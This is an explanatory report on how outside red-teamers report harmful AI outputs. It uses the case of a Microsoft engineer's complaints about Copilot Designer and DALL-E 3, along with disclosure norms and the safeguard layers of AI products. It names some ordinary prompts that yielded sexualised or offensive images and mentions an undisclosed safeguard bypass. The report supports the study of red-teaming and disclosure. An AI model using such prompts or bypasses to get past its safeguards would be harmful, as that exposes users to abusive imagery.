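# Reporting harmful AI outputs: channels for outside red-teamers, and the gap between product company and model developer

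## How flaws are reported, and which company controls what in an AI product

Reporting a harmful AI output means telling a company that its AI system has produced text or images it shouldn't have, in enough detail that someone there can find the cause and fix it. Most of the vocabulary and procedure comes from the reports of security holes that software companies have received for decades. But with AI products, the company whose name is on the app has often licensed the model from another company, and each controls only some of the possible causes of a harmful output.

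Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, ran into this with Copilot Designer, Microsoft's tool for making images from written requests. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission that when he entered just the words "car accident", some of the pictures included a sexually objectified woman. Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* that its own tests also produced offensive images. Copilot Designer relied on DALL-E 3, an image model from OpenAI. As O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Jones said the core of the problem was in OpenAI's model. He also said that people who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's own ChatGPT would not get the same harmful pictures, because the two companies used different safeguards. If he was right on both counts, OpenAI could have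 reduced the problem for everyone by changing the model, and Microsoft could have reduced it in Copilot Designer by strengthening its own safeguards.

OpenAI is the model developer here, the company that trains the underlying model and supplies it to others. Microsoft is the product company, whose app the public uses. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Microsoft at first advised Jones to take his findings to OpenAI. This is a referral, in which the company tells the reporter to go elsewhere. Microsoft could instead have tried forwarding, in which the company that receives the report passes it to the other company and keeps the case open until there is an answer.

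### Who does the testing, and what they find

A red-teamer deliberately tests a system for harmful or unsafe behavior. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a shared reporting form, sorts such testing by the tester's distance from the company. First-party testers work in-house, second-party testers work under contract, and third-party testers are independent. Outside red-teamers belong to the third group. The paper argues for outside testing partly because far more people work outside any given company than inside it, and they bring expertise that its staff may lack. It adds that outsiders have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly when a new problem turns up.

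Outside red-teamers lack an arranged way to reach the company. Before OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in October 2023, it gave external experts access to early versions and used their findings to adjust the system. Someone who finds a problem afterwards has only the contact address the company publishes, if it publishes one. Jones was in an odd position because he worked at Microsoft but was an outsider to OpenAI.

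"Flaw" is the broadest word for what a tester finds. Longpre and colleagues define it as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. Because the policy can be implicit, a sexualized picture of a car accident can count as a flaw even if the company has no written rule about car accidents.

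An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguishes them by who uses each term. Safety engineers say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" and usually mean a flaw that someone could exploit. Copilot Designer's tendency to sexualize an accident scene was therefore a flaw, and a safety engineer would call it a hazard. Whether it was a vulnerability is much less clear, since nobody had to exploit anything, and companies have disagreed about whether harmful outputs count as vulnerabilities.

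A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Jones's two-word prompt was an ordinary request, not a jailbreak, and an ordinary user could have got the same picture.

### The software precedent

A company that wants outsiders to report flaws usually starts with a vulnerability disclosure program, a published channel that has rules for reporting but offers no payment. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. In either case, someone at the company triages each report, which means first deciding whether it is valid, how severe it is and who should handle it. Many programs offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. According to Longpre and colleagues, the United States requires civilian agencies and federal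 IT contractors to adopt disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to set up a process for coordinated disclosure.

Coordinated disclosure means privately notifying every affected company, giving them time to fix the problem, and then publishing. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to the finder repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988. It is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes a report to several companies and sets the publication date.

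1. The researcher writes privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* recommends a good-faith effort at this even in cases that CERT/CC declines to handle.
2. If the vendor does not respond, or the researcher wants help for some other reason, he or she files a report with CERT/CC. Its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* warns that they may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack the time.
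3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and passes on the reporter's name, unless the reporter has asked it not to.
4. An embargo follows, the agreed period before publication in which companies prepare a fix. The vendor checks whether the report is accurate and may negotiate over the date. CERT/CC can meanwhile share the details with others whom it trusts and who can help, often including vendors whose products do not have the flaw.
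5. CERT/CC publishes a Vulnerability Note after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It credits the reporter and posts the vendor's statement, including one that disputes the finding.

CERT/CC's documents differ slightly on when the 45-day disclosure period begins. Under its policy, the period starts with the initial report, while under its instructions for reporters, it starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor. Either way, the period runs even if the vendor doesn't respond. CERT/CC will probably disclose a flaw sooner if there is evidence that attackers are already using it. It discloses later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

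CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule to a security mailing list in October of that year, in words that its present policy largely repeats. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would keep withholding exploits, the working code that demonstrates an attack, so that publication would describe the weakness without providing that code.

Other disclosers set different deadlines. Ninety days is common, and Google's Project Zero is the best-known team to use it. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy*, from a small security firm, sets a first deadline of 14 days. The firm publishes immediately if the vendor has not answered by then, and normally gives vendors who do answer up to 45 days. It chose the short first deadline because, in its experience, a vendor who stays silent for two weeks will most likely never reply, a likelihood it puts at 95%. CERT/CC considers 45 days already demanding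 for a large organization and doubts that a shorter deadline would help.

Having a default publication deadline matters more than its exact length. Without a deadline, a vendor loses nothing by leaving a report unread, since the flaw stays private and fixing it costs money. If there is a deadline and the vendor ignores the report, the finding is published on a known day with no fix ready and no statement from the vendor. The easiest way for the vendor to influence that outcome is to reply. The deadline therefore gives leverage to a reporter with no money, contract or standing at the company, who doesn't need to threaten anyone because the rule existed before the report. CERT/CC's policy gives another reason, which is that people who find flaws often feel driven to publish on their own to make the vendor act when they have no responsible route to publication. There is some evidence that the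 pressure works. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang as finding that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches.

A reporter loses this leverage if the coordinator declines the case and the reporter is unwilling to publish alone. A reporter can also give it up by signing a non-disclosure agreement, which some bounties require. CERT/CC tells reporters to consider the legal implications of such an agreement before they report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) contrasts bounty agreements that forbid disclosure indefinitely with the older norm, an embargo of a few months during which the finder could still tell other affected parties.

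They also point out that publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it is dangerous, since anyone could use it to extract harmful information. That objection applies much less to a report like Jones's, because knowing that "car accident" sometimes returns a sexualized picture helps an attacker very little.

### The layers of an AI product

To fix a harmful output, someone first has to work out which part of the product let it through. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* advises companies to put safeguards at several levels, from the model to the user interface, and to monitor for abusive users. The table lists five layers and who controls each. Microsoft doesn't say how many hours or days a change to any layer takes, so the speeds are inferred from what each change involves.

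| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Who sees the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The model developer. A product company can only switch to another model or version | Slow: new training, then new tests | Whoever hosts the model |
| The developer's own filters | The developer, or a cloud host that runs its own filters | Faster, but the change affects many products at once | Whoever hosts the model |
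| The product company's instructions and filters | The product company | Fast: often an edit to a text or a blocklist | The product company, if it keeps them |
| Interface | The product company | As fast as it can release an update | The product company, including what users flag |
| Monitoring of accounts | The host for the product company's account, the product company for individual users | Fast once someone decides to act | Each for the accounts it manages |

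OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the product's safeguards one by one. What the underlying model can draw depends on what OpenAI trained it on. OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, but made its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery looser than they were for DALL-E 2. The earlier filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which left DALL-E 2 biased against generating them. A product company has no say in such trade-offs. It can test several versions and choose the best, and Microsoft advises it to have a plan for rolling back quickly when something unexpected happens.

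OpenAI also filtered both the user's request and the finished picture with classifiers, programs that sort text or images into allowed and not allowed. Building a good one took a lot of work. On a test set of 64 unacceptable images, many with only a small offensive area, the first version of the image classifier caught one (1.6%) and the best version caught 50 (78.1%). On another test set, the improved classifier still wrongly flagged about one in ten acceptable images. Both kinds of error affect many applications, because the model and its safety filters typically sit on a shared platform, as Microsoft notes in its advice to developers. When a cloud company hosts the model, the filters may belong to that company, as they do on Microsoft's Azure service.

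The product company adds its own controls on top of the shared platform. Its main tool is the system prompt, standing instructions that go to the model together with the user's words. The Decoder described the system prompt for DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT as particularly complex. ChatGPT rewrote the user's request before passing it to the image model, filling in detail, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. OpenAI warned that red-teamers who reached the model through its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests, could get different results from those who used ChatGPT, because the two routes sometimes had different safeguards. This is consistent with what Jones said about Copilot Designer, but it does not prove that he was right about the cause.

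Rewriting can introduce new problems. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to scenes when the user had not asked for any. An unrequested person in a picture can therefore come from either the product's instructions or the model, and the user cannot tell which.

A company can also act quickly at this layer. Microsoft tells companies that build on its platform to prepare ways of blocking problematic prompts and responses "as close to real-time as possible", and then to investigate and find a long-term solution. A product company that learns of a bad response to a particular request can block that response before any question about the model's training is resolved.

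The interface determines what users can ask for and how they can complain. Microsoft suggests putting buttons beside each output with labels such as "harmful" or "inaccurate". According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, a flag icon in ChatGPT sent unsafe images to the company's research team, so complaints reached the company that had trained the model. When another company runs the product, complaints go to that company, and the model developer hears of them only if someone passes them on.

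Account monitoring deals with people who misuse a product on purpose, and it happens at two levels. A cloud host watches its direct customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that when automated checks on Amazon Bedrock, its service for hosted models, find a possible violation, it may email the address on the customer's account, and may suspend access if the customer does not respond. Microsoft advises the product company to find and block individual users who break its content rules. Neither measure helps much when the user did nothing wrong, so banning the person who typed "car accident" would not have fixed the problem.

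Who holds the logs, the stored records of users' prompts and the system's outputs, depends on who hosts the model, and the model developer may have none. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs from the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure are not available to OpenAI. Authorized Microsoft employees may read them only if the company's monitoring has flagged them or found a pattern of possible abuse. Microsoft lets some customers turn off storage for human review, in which case the product company may hold the only record.

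Bedrock works similarly. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that its own staff run, and the developers have no access to logs, prompts or outputs. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but even for these, AWS's *Data retention* page says that AWS keeps the material for up to 30 days and reviews it itself. By contrast, an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site describes the Claude models in Microsoft Foundry, its catalog of AI models, as operated by Anthropic, with processing on Anthropic's side.

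A developer that receives a complaint about an app on Azure or Bedrock cannot look up the exchange, so the reporter or the product company has to supply the request, the output and the time. Reports often omit even more basic facts. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms ask for little beyond the model's name.

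### How a harmful output differs from a software bug

With most software bugs, the same input to the same version produces the same failure, so the engineer who receives the report can reproduce it. But an image model starts from random noise and generates a new picture each time, and Jones saw the sexualized figure in only some of them. Months before his letter, OpenAI had similarly written that harmless requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in a park, could "occasionally" lead early versions of DALL-E 3 to produce suggestive images, most noticeably of women.

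Suppose a request produces a bad picture 0.7% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing no bad picture in *n* attempts is then 0.993ⁿ. This is still about 50% after 100 attempts, so an engineer could try the request that many times, see no problem and close the report in good faith. The engineer would need 427 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A useful report therefore gives the number of bad pictures and the number of attempts, whereas a software report could make do with one example. Companies also often change hosted systems without showing users a version number, and Longpre and colleagues observe that a flaw in such a system may be impossible to reproduce after a fix.

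Fixes for harmful AI outputs usually do not eliminate the problem, whereas a patch to a line of faulty code can. OpenAI reported that 0.7% of results from the launch version of DALL-E 3 were racy on a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy images, even after it had filtered the training data, built its image classifier and added a step that redrew any picture the classifier caught. Because the figure comes from a test set, it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users met the problem.

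Retraining can also fail to remove a flaw. Stability AI, the maker of the Stable Diffusion image models, filtered unsafe pictures out of the training data for version 2.1. *ART* (2024), a study that used language models to search automatically for harmless-looking prompts with harmful results, still obtained sexual images from that version. Stable Diffusion XL, a later release, produced harmful images more often than the other versions in the study.

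Newer evidence points the same way. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people judged 1,500 images from five open models and found harmful content in 89.2% of the results for gore and 47.6% for sexually explicit material. But the prompts deliberately asked for such content, and some of the models were community versions altered to get round restrictions. These rates measure what a determined user can obtain, so they cannot be compared with the rate at which innocent requests produce harmful images.

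The remaining difference is that a weakness in one company's model may also exist in its rivals' models. *Position* (2024), which compared versions of Stable Diffusion with Midjourney and DALL-E, found that every model it tested sometimes produced inappropriate images in response to prompts that only implied them, though the closed commercial systems produced milder ones.

Software products also share flaws, and coordinators such as CERT/CC spend much of their time on them. The usual cause is a common component, so a coordinator can ask which products contain it. Image models from different companies may share a flaw without sharing any code. OpenAI suggested that part of the problem with sexualized pictures of women came from publicly available image data, which may contain more such pictures of women to begin with. Any developer that trains on similar data could end up with a similar tendency,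 but that doesn't identify which models are affected. To find out whether a rival's model has the flaw, someone has to run the same request on it enough times.

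## The Copilot Designer reports, December 2023 to March 2024

The fullest record of Shane Jones's reports is a letter he sent to a committee of Microsoft's board on March 6, 2024. *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024) attaches his letters to politicians and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, along with an open letter posted on LinkedIn and a post from Microsoft's internal network. These documents show what Jones told people and when, but they are much weaker evidence of what his managers told him privately or whether his technical findings were right.

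Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, but he tested image generators outside his job. He called it "personal" red-teaming. Tom's Hardware reported that he was not on Microsoft's AI team, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* says he did the testing in his free time. Other accounts were less clear. The Seattle technology site GeekWire called him an AI engineering leader, and CNN's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images* gave the impression that red-teaming was part of his work.

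He was therefore an insider at Microsoft but not at OpenAI, where he had to report through the same website as everyone else. As a Microsoft employee, he could use an internal incident system, write to the Office of Responsible AI and meet the managers of Copilot Designer. An outside red-teamer would have had none of these channels. Because he had them, lack of access does not explain why he struggled to get Microsoft to act. But Microsoft could also order him to take down a public letter, which it could not order an outsider to do. The case is evidence of how Microsoft routed a report from its own staff, but only weak evidence of how it treated reports from outside.

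### The first report and the deleted letter

On December 1, 2023, Jones told his leadership team that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. By his account, they told him to also file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He received a reply the same day and later gave the text to GeekWire. The sender explained that the team monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cybersecurity threats, and that the report didn't seem to affect either. The sender suggested that Jones submit feedback on OpenAI's website and ended with "I am proceeding with case closure."

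GeekWire identified the team only by its connection to Report It Now. Judging by the message, the team defended Microsoft's own systems against intruders, and its test made sense for that job. But getting a violent image out of Copilot Designer does not involve breaking into Microsoft's network or taking over anyone's account, so the team would have closed the case under that test however bad the image was. By closing it, the team decided that the report belonged elsewhere, but made no finding on whether Jones was right. The team also did not use the message to direct him to the people responsible for Copilot Designer, which was Microsoft's own product and ran on the same model.

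Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website on December 9 and says he got no reply. On December 14 he published an open letter on LinkedIn to OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had an observer. He urged OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately in its own products and its API. He wrote that the weakness allowed users to create "disturbing, violent images" and that OpenAI still had not fixed it.

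In the LinkedIn letter, Jones also criticized how OpenAI had built the product. He wanted a review of the whole development process, beginning with the removal of harmful material from the training data. He thought adding filters to a dangerous model afterwards was not enough, especially if nobody had tested the filters rigorously and they relied "on AI to monitor AI". He expected OpenAI would probably have to retrain the model before releasing it again.

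Five days was a short wait, well below CERT/CC's 45 days and even RCE Security's 14. But Jones did not describe his technique in the letter, so it was of little use to anyone who wanted to copy him. Without that description, however, readers couldn't judge whether the finding justified withdrawing an entire model.

Jones promptly told Microsoft about the letter. Shortly afterwards, he says, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department, CELA, demanded that he delete it immediately and would email its reasons later. He reluctantly did so. According to his January letter, he never received the explanation, although he asked for it repeatedly over the following month and offered to help fix the weakness.

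The order to delete the post is known from Jones's account, and Microsoft didn't address it in the statements GeekWire printed. Jones suspected a conflict between Microsoft's commercial interests and the charter of OpenAI's nonprofit, under which the organization's primary duty is to humanity. But he acknowledged that he didn't know whether Microsoft had passed his letter to OpenAI's board or had only wanted to avoid bad press. A legal department could also have ordinary reasons to object when an employee publicly attacks a business partner's product. Without the promised email, there is no way to tell why Jones was told to delete the post.

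### The January letter and the companies' denials

In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. 404 Media, a technology news outlet, reported that they came from a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer, another Microsoft app that relied on DALL-E 3. On January 30 Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He called the images an example of the abuse he had worried about, and said Microsoft had known of the weaknesses and the potential for abuse. He did not claim that the group had used his technique. Microsoft said it was investigating and had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution".

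Jones asked the four officials to look into DALL-E 3, similar products, and how the companies behind them were run. He also wanted the government to create a system for reporting and tracking AI problems, and to protect employees who used it.

Both companies replied through GeekWire. Microsoft said it had looked into Jones's report and found that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in its AI image products. It said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Microsoft later said it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's standard channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior Microsoft product leader had shared his feedback with OpenAI.

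OpenAI said it had investigated the report immediately and had likewise confirmed that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. It also listed its existing safeguards.

If Microsoft's later addition is accurate, the company both referred Jones to OpenAI and forwarded his report. But neither company said when Microsoft forwarded the report or when OpenAI investigated it, and Jones said he had heard nothing from OpenAI. He said that, as of five o'clock on the day of his January letter, nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns either. OpenAI could have investigated at once and still left him believing that it had ignored him. According to GeekWire, he published the LinkedIn letter because he had received no response, so a short reply with OpenAI's finding might have prevented it.

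Jones claimed that the technique got past "some of the guardrails", while both companies denied that it bypassed their safety systems, and the dispute remains unresolved. Both could be partly right, because there were several layers of safeguards and a request might pass the check on the user's words but fail the check on the finished picture. But Jones also said that he could use the technique to create disturbing images, which is harder to reconcile with the denials. Perhaps he and the companies disagreed about which images the filters should stop, or perhaps OpenAI changed something between his tests and its own. These are guesses, because neither side published its test results. The companies could examine their own filters and logs, which Jones could not, but they also had an interest in finding no bypass. The December finding is therefore best treated as an unproven claim.

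### Harmful pictures from harmless requests

Jones's strongest evidence came later and did not depend on bypassing safeguards. On February 14 he posted on Viva Engage, Microsoft's internal social network, in a channel for reaching senior leaders. By his count, the post received more than 70,000 views. He called on Microsoft to temporarily remove Copilot Designer from public use and repeated the words "we have to act", which chief executive Satya Nadella had used about deepfakes in an NBC interview.

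The internal post's main example was the prompt "car accident." One result showed a woman kneeling in front of the car in only her underwear, and others showed women in lingerie on the hood or walking past. The engineer also reported that the prompt "pro choice" routinely produced insensitive or alarming pictures. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* described some of them, including demons eating infants.

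Other prompts were less innocent. One explicitly asked for teenagers with assault rifles, and the complaint was that Microsoft should have refused the request instead of producing the image. Jones conceded that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting images with widespread gun violence and blood.

The denials in January concerned only a particular way around the filters, not the complaint about harmless requests. Other people could test that complaint without knowing a secret method. Engadget reported that CNBC, which had interviewed Jones, used the standard version of the product to recreate almost every scenario he had described.

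In an opinion piece, a Tom's Hardware writer said he had entered "Jewish boss" several times and got antisemitic stereotypes in almost all the results. Independently of Jones, he had been reporting offensive output from Copilot Designer and other image generators since early January.

These tests are good evidence that ordinary requests could produce offensive pictures. They don't reliably show how often this happened, because reporters were looking for bad results and did not publish how many attempts they made. The more than 200 images that Jones collected and sent to the board have the same limitation, because he did not state how many he had generated in total.

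In his internal post and both of his March letters, Jones quoted the same passage, in which OpenAI admitted that harmless prompts could lead to suggestive images. But the passage describes an early version of DALL-E 3, and Jones left out the 0.7% rate that OpenAI reported for the launch version in the same document. The document supports his claim that OpenAI knew of the tendency before release, but his claim that the problem remained unsolved in Copilot Designer rests instead on his own pictures and CNBC's.

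### Why ChatGPT's safeguards matter to the case

In March, Jones texted O'Brien of the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already addressed "many of the issues with Copilot Designer". This was his most important technical claim, because it implied that Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem itself.

Jones did not publish a side-by-side test, and a fair one would need to account for at least two things. First, Jones wrote of "the version of DALL·E 3 used by Copilot Designer", and if ChatGPT used a different version, that might explain part of the gap. Second, ChatGPT rewrote requests, so DALL-E 3 may never have received the bare words "car accident" from a ChatGPT user. An effect from rewriting would still support Jones's conclusion, since a product company can rewrite requests too.

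Before Jones reported anything, Microsoft was already offering a service that scored how likely a picture was to be racy. OpenAI had used it to clean up the training examples for its own classifier of sexualized images. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no verdicts too unreliable and set its own threshold after people had checked a sample of 1,024 images.

The comparison with ChatGPT also weakens part of Jones's original argument. In December he had asked OpenAI to withdraw DALL-E 3 from every product and argued that filters added after training were not enough. If ChatGPT's safeguards dealt with many of the problems, added safeguards could help a good deal, and a full withdrawal was harder to justify. By March the narrower case against Copilot Designer was the stronger one, and Microsoft couldn't reasonably answer it by sending him to OpenAI.

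### The mailbox at the Office of Responsible AI

Jones had reported several problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, including the car-accident pictures. In his letter to the board, he described the channel as an email address that went to five employees. People who wrote to it got no tracking number, and he knew of no promised response time. He did not think anyone monitored it around the clock.

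Jones also wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him in a meeting that the leader's team did not receive the reports about its products that people sent to the office. If this is right, a report could reach the correct company without reaching anyone able to change the product. Jones's letter is the only evidence for these details, but they are specific enough for the board to check easily, and an employee would have taken a considerable risk by inventing them in a letter to his own company's directors.

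Microsoft called its internal channels "robust", while Jones called its responsible AI processes "confusing, inconsistent, and immature". He wanted Microsoft to copy its cybersecurity arrangements and build a tool that tracked each AI report from the first message to a resolution. His own experience suggests that reports would also have needed to go to a team responsible for dealing with them. He had received a reply from the security incident system within a day, but its staff closed the case because they were not responsible for harmful images.

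Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day through product feedback, and that he had heard there were too few people to investigate them all. Engadget repeated both claims as his allegations. The number, if accurate, covers feedback of every kind, and it isn't clear how many of the complaints concerned harmful pictures.

### The letters of March 6 and the replies

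Jones had also met with staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee before March. On March 6 he sent letters with different requests to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and to Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC.

He asked the board to investigate whether CELA had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the LinkedIn letter. He also asked for an independent investigation of Microsoft's decision to market AI products without disclosing known risks, and an independent review of how the company handled reports about AI. Quartz attributed these requests to the FTC letter, but they appear in the letter to the board.

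His more modest request to the FTC was that it help educate the public, particularly parents and teachers, and work with companies on clearer disclosure of AI risks. He told Khan that Microsoft had refused to withdraw Copilot Designer and had then failed to adopt his lesser suggestions of adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft was meanwhile advertising Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device."

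In the board letter, Jones cited Google as a better example, which had recently suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced offensive and historically inaccurate ones. Jones's letters came during a wider debate about outside testing. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024) noted that, about a day earlier, more than 100 academics, executives and other experts had called on AI companies to better support independent safety research.

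Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns in line with company policy and that it appreciated Jones's work testing its technology. O'Brien reported that the company again pointed to the internal channels it had recommended. In the statements that O'Brien and Quartz quoted, Microsoft did not dispute that Copilot Designer had made the pictures. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI immediately answered CNN's request for comment.

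### What changed afterwards

Microsoft changed the product within days. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Copilot Designer began blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to draw children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* reported that Microsoft told CNBC on March 8 that it was making adjustments and adding controls to strengthen its safety filters.

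Microsoft did not say publicly that Jones's letters had prompted the changes, but a connection is very likely, given the timing and the overlap between the blocked prompts and the examples in his reports. He had complained internally about the "pro choice" pictures and the teenagers with rifles by February 14, and the blocks appeared about three weeks later, just after the press coverage. Microsoft could add blocks this quickly at its own layer, without waiting for OpenAI to retrain DALL-E 3.

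The blocks were also crude. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reported that a request for a picture of a "pro choice person" now produced a notice that some words were automatically blocked and that the system sometimes blocked safe content by mistake. CNBC could still generate images of car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and the prompt "automobile accident" still produced women in revealing clothing on wrecked cars, so the original flaw had survived the first round of changes. When the Windows Central writer tried a similar request, the tool refused one wording and accepted another, but none of the resulting pictures included women dressed that way. A few attempts can't show whether Microsoft had improved the product between the two tests or the writer had better luck.

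The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. News coverage from that week does not mention an FTC investigation or the board opening any of the inquiries Jones requested, but it appeared too early to show whether either body acted later. *Shane Jones*, an undated case study by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market but updated some of its safety features. It also reports that Jones continued to work at Microsoft and to test AI products in his spare time.

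## Why sending a reporter to the other company leaves gaps

Microsoft had a reasonable argument for sending Jones to OpenAI, since DALL-E 3 was OpenAI's model and only OpenAI could retrain it. But a referral to the right company can still leave the problem unfixed. An outsider who can't see either company's systems has to follow up, and the referring company may stop working on a problem it could partly fix.

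### How referrals fail

A company can close a case as soon as it refers the reporter to another company, before that company has accepted the report. Microsoft's security team closed Jones's case on the day he filed it, and he then had to find out whether OpenAI would take it. If he had given up then, Microsoft's case would have stayed closed without OpenAI ever opening one.

An invented example gives a sense of how many reports this could lose. Suppose a report needs three handoffs. The product company tells the reporter to contact the developer, and the reporter has to actually do so. The developer's intake staff then have to send the report to the team that works on the model. Finally, that team has to get a fix, or at least a warning, back to the product company. If each handoff succeeds for 70% of the reports that reach it, then out of 1,000 reports, 700 get past the first handoff, 490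 past the second and 343 past the third:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

Only about 34% of the reports get all the way through, even though the people at each stage see most of them succeed. Making one handoff perfect would raise that share to just 49%. To deliver 90% of reports, each handoff would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

Even when a report reaches the developer, the developer may not be able to reproduce the problem. For example, a product's instructions might tell the model to add people to every picture and make the scene dramatic. A developer who enters only the user's words, without those instructions, may get nothing but harmless pictures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of who should answer for AI systems built by several companies, notes that a risk may come from how the companies' technologies interact and may not appear until someone uses the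 finished product. Testing each part separately could miss such a flaw.

The product company can't always tell where the fault lies either. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that a company building on another's AI service may not know about a problem until it notices unexpected behavior, and may then struggle to work out where the problem arose, why, and what it can do about it. Its referral can therefore be a guess about the cause. If the guess is wrong, the developer finds nothing and closes its case, weeks after the product company closed its own.

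While the developer investigates, users keep seeing the harmful output unless the product company adds a temporary safeguard. A company that thinks the report is about someone else's model has little reason to add one. Microsoft didn't need OpenAI's help to block the prompt "pro choice" in Copilot Designer, but the block appeared only in early March 2024, about three months after Jones first reported problems with DALL-E 3 internally.

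The reporter often can't tell the developer which model produced the output. An app may not display the model's name or version, and the product company can switch models without telling anyone. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People can use it through Anthropic's website, through its API, or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. The product company can look up which model it was using at the time, but the reporter would have to guess and might write to the wrong developer.

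Public records are unlikely to help much. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped. More than two organizations may also be involved. Cobbe and colleagues mention companies that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3 as copywriting software and Amazon's facial recognition as exam-monitoring software sold to universities. A student who complained to the university about the exam software would be two steps away from Amazon.

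Each company also has its own rules on which reports it accepts. Microsoft's security team looked for a threat to Microsoft's network and accounts. A developer's security team may look for a vulnerability in its model and turn away reports about offensive content. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that AI vendors' disclosure policies rarely accept such reports. Both companies can therefore apply their rules correctly and neither will handle the report. Even within one company, the reporter may have to choose between channels. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports, and that this confuses even experienced researchers.

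Finally, the reporter usually has no right to an answer. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their actions to a body that can impose consequences. A court or regulator can do that, but an outside red-teamer can't. In software, CERT/CC's publication deadline partly makes up for this. A plain referral has no deadline, so neither company loses anything by staying silent. Laws on incident reporting have begun to create some duties, but a duty to tell an authority doesn't oblige a company to answer the person who found the flaw.

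### Why each company expects the other to act

None of these failures requires bad faith. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports on interviews about possible harms with 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They consistently acknowledged that harms could happen, but saw dealing with them as someone else's job, almost always outside their own team.

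One engineer who had built machine translation demonstrations out of existing components did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath them, because he had not written it. He also believed that "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the finished service. At a company much closer to the final user, which made virtual reality software for military clients, a technical lead was relieved that program managers stood between him and the customers. Another participant had no time set aside for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

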